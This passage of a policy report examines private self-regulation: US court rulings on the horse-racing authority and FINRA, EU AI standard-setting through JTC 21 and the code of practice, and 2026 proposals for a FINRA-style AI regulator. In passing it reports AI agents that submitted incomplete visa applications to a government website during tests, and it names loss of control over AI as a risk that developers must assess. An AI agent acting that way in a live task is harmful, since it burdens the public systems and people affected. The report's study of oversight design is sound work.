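Congress responded within six weeks, in December 2022, by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The wording is close to that of the SEC's power over FINRA. The change satisfied the Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, and later the Eighth, which includes Arkansas and Iowa. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking but objected to the Authority's power to enforce the rules.

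In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three courts' decisions and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case the Court had upheld a telephone subsidy whose private administrator made calculations and proposals but left final decisions to a public agency. The Sixth Circuit upheld the racing act again in December 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again ruled against the Authority's enforcement powers (Foretek, 2026, *5th Circ. Says FTC Can't Outsource Horse-Racing Enforcement*). Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* lists subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines among the powers at issue. It reports that the Eighth Circuit's new decision is pending and predicts that the dispute will return to the Supreme Court.

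The courts disagree about when the FTC must be able to intervene. The FTC can review the Authority's penalties afresh, and the Sixth Circuit reasoned that the agency could also write rules to restrain investigations before they began. The Fifth Circuit looked at what the act lets the Authority do without asking the FTC first. Someone whose stable the Authority has searched gets little help from a review months later. But an SRO that needed permission for every search or subpoena would lose much of the speed Congress created it for.

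The Authority still operates in most racing states, but its legal position varies by state. Texas has refused to take part and cannot send broadcasts of its races to other states for betting. Louisiana still can, because an injunction protects it from the Authority. Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, had joined the challenge and called the June ruling a victory over "federal overreach" (EIN Presswire, *Attorney General Liz Murrill applauds court victory for Louisiana horsemen*).

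FINRA faces a similar dispute. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, which would put it out of business, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court did not question FINRA's power to write rules that the SEC approves.

### Lawful and still open to capture

| Arrangement | What the private group decides | What the public agency can do | Outcome in court |
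|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1935 law | Hours and wages for competitors | Nothing | Struck down, 1936 |
| Tobacco inspection | Whether inspection applies to a market | Write and run the inspections | Upheld, 1939 |
| Coal, 1937 law | What prices to propose | Approve, reject or change them | Upheld, 1940 |
| Amtrak's standards, with the arbitrator removed | Whether to agree to a standard | Refuse to agree | Upheld, 2018 |
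| Racing rules, original act | The text of the rules | Check that they fit the act | Struck down by the Fifth Circuit, 2022 |
| Racing rules, amended act | What rules to propose | Approve, reject or change them | Accepted by three appeals courts |

Under these decisions, a private group may draft rules for its industry if a public agency must approve them. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated the agency must also be able to edit them. FERC would fail that stricter test, although it can consider whether a standard is in the public interest. The law on enforcement is less settled, but courts are more likely to uphold an SRO's powers if its supervising agency can intervene before a penalty takes effect.

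Courts applying the doctrine look at who has the final legal authority, whereas capture depends on how people use that authority. An agency that can change any rule therefore satisfies the courts even if it approves every draft it receives. If the agency lacks the staff to check a draft, or its head shares the industry's aims, the industry may in practice write the final text. Thomas thinks an SRO's board is now a better safeguard than the agency that supervises it, since the president can dismiss the heads of formally independent agencies at will. On that view, who holds the majority on FINRA's board matters more than it did in 1996.

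The doctrine also protects people from rules that their competitors impose, but it offers much less protection to people harmed when an industry blocks a rule. The coal companies in the 1936 case could complain that their rivals were regulating them. If the tobacco growers had voted no, their market would have gone without inspection, but by the court's reasoning this would not have violated anyone's constitutional rights. Requiring an industry's consent to a safety rule can therefore be lawful even if the industry never gives it.

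## AI standards in the European Union: private committees and late rules

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), relies on private standards bodies to write the technical details of the EU's AI law. It can reject their texts but cannot edit them, as is the case for FERC with electricity standards. If the private bodies fail, the Commission may write its own specifications, which FERC cannot do. In early 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI, although the standards were so late that it had already proposed postponing the legal duties they were meant to explain.

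### How a private standard gains legal force

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Apart from a few bans, its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. A company that puts such a system on the market must manage its risks, check the training data and provide for human oversight. The act sets out these duties in general terms. For example, it requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define how much risk that is.

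Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies to write a standard. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR.
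2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote on the final version.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Companies that follow the standard then enjoy a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat their systems as meeting the legal requirements it covers.

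A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and risk. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its legal effect.

Companies influence the drafting and the national bodies' votes, but they have no right to approve the result. If they persuaded enough national bodies to vote a standard down, the act would still bind them, and they could not rely on a presumption of conformity.

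As a backstop, the Commission can issue "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption. As passed in 2024, the act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and the Commission expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. A company that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

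In its February 2026 reply, the Commission said it was not planning to develop common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Until then, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It had some of the expertise needed to write specifications, since about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards a year earlier, but writing a draft takes more people than reviewing one. Industry groups have resisted a separate proposal on common specifications in EU product law. Their *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* warned of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between industry and public authorities. They have reason to worry, because the Commission would have less need of industry's specifications if it readily wrote its own.

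### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members. It found 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
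|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete because the researchers could not confirm every membership. The Commission put the committee's size at more than 200 experts, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at over 300. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentioned the committee online, but consultants may be easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants because they use it to find clients.

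JTC 21's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of members. The European Commission responded to the group's count in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it acknowledged that industry held a majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. CEN and CENELEC later sent the Ombudsman a statement that described their confidentiality rules and their efforts to inform the public but gave no membership figures.

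A year after conceding that industry had a majority, the Commission cited a survey by a JTC 21 task group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check how many people replied. The survey and the campaign group's list may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants on the list counted as independents, 62 per cent of its 143 people would come from outside industry.

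Membership of the national bodies matters more for the votes. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports that industry makes up 56 per cent of the French AI committee, 50 per cent of the British and 58 per cent of the Dutch. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had made very similar points at a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though the rules required them to present the position their national bodies had agreed.

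EU law gives consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses the right to take part in standard-setting through four organisations, which receive EU funding but have no vote. Trade unions receive about €366,000 a year for their work on all European standards, including AI. These groups still have some influence, since the small-business organisation leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and a trade union representative leads the task group on inclusiveness.

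Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. The Commission replied that draft standards were not yet part of EU law, and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

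### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. It did not publish a reference to the first standard, EN 18286, until October 2026. EN 18286 covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with only that part of the act.

Quality management had also caused one of JTC 21's longest disputes. The global standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001. American technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it, according to an expert who worked on both global and European AI standards and spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory. A Microsoft employee had edited the global standard and also edited JTC 21's work on quality management.

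Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covered an organisation's procedures, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defined risk as risk to the organisation, which could have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where the act required. The dispute delayed the start of work by over a year.

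The companies failed to get their preferred text adopted whole, but the dispute still took time. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that the delay was deliberate, to keep the work at ISO and IEC, where civil society has less access. That suspicion is unproven, and a company that sells worldwide also has an honest reason to want the same standard everywhere.

Much of the delay probably had more ordinary causes. The EU had never before used harmonised standards to show that products respected fundamental rights. Engineers can test whether a toy catches fire, but they have no comparable test for how much bias is acceptable in recruitment software. The Commission first requested the standards before the act was final, and had to replace that request in 2025. Its officials reviewed the drafts that February and found problems with their level of technical detail,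 their scope and how they fitted together. These problems suggest the drafters found the task hard, although vague requirements may also suit a company that wants weak ones.

Volunteers are slow to reach consensus in any field. Jan Ellsberger, director-general of ETSI, another European standards body, told Euronews that adopting a standard could take from months to several years, and that more commitment from industry sped it up. If he is right, companies can slow a standard by giving their engineers less time to work on it, without openly opposing it.

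In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a standard was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would leave any comments for the next version. Stakeholders in member countries can comment during the enquiry even if they do not belong to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The shortcut therefore disadvantaged outsiders more than the experts who had written the drafts.

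### Tying the law to the standards

A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the start date would depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate compliance support was available. Parliament and the national governments rejected this link and set fixed dates. The new law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

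| High-risk systems | Original start | Start under the 2025 proposal | Start under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, but no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, but no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

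Companies would have gained from delay under the proposal. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 July. If a dispute in JTC 21 had held up the confirmation for three months, the duties would have started three months later. Delay beyond 2 June 2027 would have gained companies nothing more, because the final deadline would then have applied anyway. In the terms of the bargaining model, the fallback during any disagreement would have been no high-risk duties.

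Delay also has longer-lasting benefits for companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start falls under the act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities are subject to further rules. Each month of delay therefore lets companies launch more products that may escape the duties for years.

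The proposal would have given some of JTC 21's members a reason to prolong its work, though the companies would not have fully controlled the start date. The Commission could have relied on guidance or common specifications instead of waiting for JTC 21, and the final deadlines limited what companies could gain from delay. Companies that had already paid to comply would not have wanted delay, because they would have lost their advantage over slower competitors. The proposal cannot explain JTC 21's earlier lateness, because the committee had fallen behind while the original dates were still fixed.

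There was a practical case for postponement. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimate that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI industry association, so he has an interest in the answer, but redesigning and documenting a complex product plainly takes time. By this estimate, the standards had to be ready by early December 2026 to be useful for the first deadline, so CEN and CENELEC's target of late 2026 left almost no room for further delay.

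The 2026 law gave companies the longest postponement the Commission had proposed, even if the standards arrived early, but it ended the reward for delaying the standards further. From December 2027, a company without a standard to follow will have to use its own methods to prove, for example, that its remaining risks are acceptable, so late standards will hurt companies too. They will also make enforcement harder, because authorities will have to argue case by case about what vague duties mean.

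Some of the incentive remains. According to Legal 500, the law's recitals attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Lawmakers could change the dates again for the same reasons, though Legal 500 advises companies not to count on it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could comply until harmonised standards existed. Their duties began on 2 August 2025 whether or not the code was ready. If the code was late or inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself.

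The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Model developers could comment like everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this privileged access and predicted that the developers would do most of the work. However, the chairs decided what went into each draft, and no developer had a vote.

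The chairs published the first draft in November 2024 and the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the act's deadline. One of the most disputed changes concerned systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among them, but in the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Companies still had to assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation.

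Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested against making some risks optional. The change suited the developers, but it also had a legal justification, because the act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The final code requires developers to consider possible risks to fundamental rights when they look for dangers beyond the four.

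The code contains substantive requirements despite the developers' access. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that it requires extensive precautions against misuse and cyberattacks, whereas relatively little of the act deals with misuse. They still worry that industry's part in writing standards, and companies' discretion in applying the rules, could weaken limits on AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

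By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Its refusal did not block the code or exempt Meta from the act, but Meta had to show compliance in another way.

In the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, but since 2 August 2026 it can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaches of the act, because the code is not law. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office has the support of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,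 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned two of the code's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents.

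## American proposals in 2026 for an industry-backed AI regulator

In 2026 the United States had no federal law comparable to the European Union's AI law, which left private committees to fill in the details, and officials dealt with worrying models one at a time. In June the government imposed export controls that led the developer Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that these demands were excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

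That summer, developers, officials and independent writers proposed more permanent arrangements. Several wanted developers to fund a private body that a federal agency would supervise, as the SEC supervises FINRA.

### Google's Frontier AI Regulatory Organization

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. FARO would write safety and security standards for the most capable models and, before a release, check that developers had followed them. Google argued that a private body could pay market salaries, hire people with security clearances and move faster than an ordinary agency.

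Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of the FARO. At first, a frontier model could be defined as one trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google considers that a crude measure of danger, so the FARO or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would replace it with a test of what a model can do. If the FARO wrote the test, it would decide which companies it regulates.

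The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google does not say how many of each there would be, who would appoint them or which group would hold the majority.

The supervisor's powers are also unclear. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department as supervisor and describes existing bodies of this kind as subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". It does not specify whether the agency could rewrite a standard, or write one that the FARO had failed to produce. Its examples include NERC and FINRA, which differ on this point, since FERC can only send a NERC standard back while the SEC can change a FINRA rule itself. Google also lists the American Medical Association, although state boards, not the association, license doctors.

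Audits would begin before the FARO had any standards to enforce. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. Each year it would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed the framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit. A company with an undemanding framework could pass it easily. Audits against common standards would come later.

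Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. The company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Google wants to protect trade secrets and keep security weaknesses from people who might exploit them, which are good reasons to withhold parts of a report. But if the FARO published nothing, outsiders could not tell what the auditors had found or whether the FARO had acted on it.

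### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. His standards body would mainly test models. Developers would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, every frontier model, including foreign and open-source ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

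Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would create its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who might otherwise train their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger were serious enough.

Industry would probably provide most of the body's funding. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but Hassabis, like Google, does not say who would hold the majority. He also does not say how far the federal overseer could change the body's decisions. Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the plan.

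A few days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Its anonymous sources said that technology companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and developers wanted more predictable treatment. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but one source said President Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal notes that it was still unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do.

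### Thomas's design

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in April, fills many of these gaps. The SRO's technical staff would draft rules with help from engineers lent by the developers. The board would vote on the drafts, and no rule would take effect without the supervisor's approval. The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

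Thomas would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules because he fears that a politically motivated supervisor might otherwise take over the drafting. The supervisor could edit rules only on subjects within the SRO's remit, and would have to give reasons and invite public comment on its requests. Courts could review disputes.

He would create the supervisor by building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests AI models. He thinks the SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing SROs, but lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The supervisor would also set the membership threshold, because established developers would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

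Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one, which would make it harder for a single company to push through rules that hurt its rivals. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but have no vote.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent seat. The candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could then veto the choice. On a board with ten industry governors, a candidate would need six of their votes, so five of them could block any candidate.

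Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this rule would probably exclude people who were hostile to it or ignorant of AI. But the independents get no matching say over the industry governors. He also does not explain what happens if the two groups cannot agree. On a board with twelve independent seats and ten industry ones, three unfilled independent seats would give the industry a majority. (The first independent governors could not be chosen this way, so Congress would name them or set up a selection committee.)

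| Proposal | Who drafts | Who approves | Can the supervisor amend? | Board majority | Is membership compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | The FARO | Not specified, though the supervisor has a veto | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, for developers of frontier models |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Testing is voluntary at first, compulsory later |
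| Treasury plan, as reported | Technology and finance firms help to set standards | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas's SRO | SRO staff, with engineers on loan from developers | The board, then the supervisor | Yes, within limits, and it can write its own rule | Independent governors | Yes, for American frontier developers |

### Plans with a public agency in charge

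OpenAI had proposed a different arrangement on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would set the basic duties by law, starting from those that California, New York and Illinois had already adopted. CAISI would become permanent and have to evaluate the most capable models before release.

CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from agency delays, but it would also make review before release depend on CAISI's budget, which Congress would control and developers could lobby over.

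According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a government agency modelled on the FAA, the American aviation regulator, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Axios contrasts this with Hassabis's plan and with a proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman for an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Only Amodei's plan, as Axios describes it, would give a government agency the final decision on each release from the start.

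Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is the most explicit about keeping developers out of rule-writing. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, it accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should have real input, but argues that "input is different from authorship". Under its proposal, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and review those standards regularly. A new edition of the standards could change the technical requirements but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger precaution was feasible, the regulator could require it of the others.

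Private verifiers would enter ARI's system gradually:

1. The government would carry out all the examinations.
2. If enough competent verifiers emerged, a developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would examine the same risk as well.
3. Eventually two verifiers would examine each risk. The developer would choose one and the government the other.

The government would still do some of the examinations itself and would never let others decide whether a framework was good enough. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

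#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, which was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, using the normal public notice-and-comment process. Developers could comment like anyone else, but they would have no vote and no exclusive right to draft the requirements.

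The strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its precautions were adequate. The verifier would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it intended to address any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish the report, with sensitive parts removed.

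A verifier could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, whereas Google's auditors would start from a fixed set of documents and report privately. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model.

An organisation applying for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two licensed verifiers might therefore test the same developer differently, and the developer could hire the one it expected to be more lenient. The bill counters this risk with minimum requirements for all assessments and rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected.

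The bill would also let the under secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds, but not lower them. Officials could therefore use the thresholds to release companies from the act, but not to cover a smaller developer that had found a cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

| Proposal | Who sets binding standards | Who examines developers | Who picks a private examiner | Who can stop a release |
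|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Congress, with technical standards from CAISI | CAISI and private auditors | The developer, for annual audits | CAISI cannot |
| ARI | A federal regulator | The government, later joined by private verifiers | The developer picks one, and later the government picks another | The government, subject to court review |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | A licensed private verifier | The developer | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |

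#### Competing private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that several private regulators compete for developers' business. The government would license and oversee them. Developers that chose to join one would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition might reward quick, competent regulators, but developers could also leave a strict regulator for a lenient one. Ball relied on the government to revoke the licences of regulators that did their job badly.

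SB 813, a California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, started from a similar idea. The state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some claims for injury or damage.

### What developers would and would not control

None of the published texts gives developers a veto over rules the government writes. Even under Thomas's design, which gives the industry the most clearly defined role, the supervisor could impose a rule that every developer opposed.

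Google, Hassabis and Thomas would instead have a private body write the first draft of standards. This could become a pre-approval right if only that body could draft standards and the supervisor could only accept or reject them. Thomas rules this out, but Google does not, because its proposal includes a government veto but no power to amend or replace a standard.

Developers would hold a pre-approval right only if they controlled the body, so the missing board majorities matter. A majority of seats would let developers decide which drafts the supervisor saw, while a minority gives them information and a voice. Thomas's plan would give them a minority of votes on rules but a veto over new independent governors, so their influence over the text of the rules would be indirect and slow.

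Google's plan, OpenAI's plan, the FRONTIER Act and the later stages of ARI's plan would let developers choose their auditors, which is a weaker power than approving safety rules in advance. A developer that picks a friendly auditor may get a lenient verdict on its own conduct, but it cannot change the standard for its competitors or block a new one. However, under the procedural audits that Google proposes as a first step, the developer would also write the framework that the auditor checks.

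OpenAI's proposed rule on missed deadlines falls into a different category. It would give developers no say over any standard, but the law would let them release a model if CAISI had not finished evaluating it by the deadline.

### Constitutional limits

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, examines whether such bodies could survive a legal challenge in *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. Legal Theory Blog reproduces his abstract in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He takes seriously the case for delegation, which is that the US government has less expertise than the developers, its procedures are slow and sometimes arbitrary, and it is poorly equipped to fund the science of testing models. Other countries might also accept an independent evaluator more readily than a government-run one.

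Frazier still considers this argument incomplete. He points out that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed and run into constitutional barriers, which its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

The coal and horse racing cases suggest which designs would run into those barriers. Courts have allowed private bodies to draft rules when a public agency can reject or change them. Thomas's design fits that pattern. Google's probably would too if each standard needed the agency's approval, but it would be easier to challenge if standards took effect unless the agency vetoed them. If the agency had no power to amend standards, the design would face the objection the Fifth Circuit raised against the original horse racing act.

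Enforcement would be legally riskier. Thomas would let the SRO examine developers and impose lighter penalties, with appeals to its board, the supervisor and then a federal court. He would also let the supervisor enforce the rules itself, because he thinks exclusive private enforcement would be open to challenge. That might satisfy the Sixth Circuit, but the Fifth Circuit objected to what the racing Authority could do before the FTC became involved, and an AI regulator would likewise start searching company records without its supervisor's prior approval.

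Thomas thinks legislation is needed to make membership compulsory, make the rules binding and grant an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the meantime, he suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust claims. CAISI could approve the group's testing guidelines, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them.

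### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

The administration considered acting without Congress. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the companies that make the most advanced models, but that the order then stalled. Two people who had seen a draft described it to the publication.

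On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which described the body as modelled on FINRA. A body that the companies set up themselves could agree on tests and share information, but without a law it could not bind developers that did not join.

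On 29 September Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

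*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, lists the accord's four layers of commitments. A company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor will do the same. An independent committee of the company's board will review the audits and enforce any repairs. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

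Each company writes its own standards under the accord, so nobody needs a veto over them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that same day in January. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it had to have the standards that the auditor would check. CNA's account of the meeting mentions no plan for an SRO.

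#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It is headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The other members named in Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* are also government officials, including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC. AI companies have no seat on the task force, but it will consult them along with consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations.

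The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government's responsibility for it should be. Early statements differ on who should police the industry. In an interview published the day before Trump's announcement, Bessent called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Two weeks later, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

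Clayton's task force is considering mandatory reporting of safety incidents. He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would protect them from competition. According to Baker Botts, the task force's first meeting, in late October, was to discuss how existing laws might apply to AI. Applying existing laws would require neither a new regulator nor the industry's consent.

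#### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both totals fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a bill creating an AI regulator would still need Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

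If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The original would have overridden state laws on several of the subjects it covers. Her version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would give developers a vote on the rules.

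## Would approval rights for AI developers reproduce capture?

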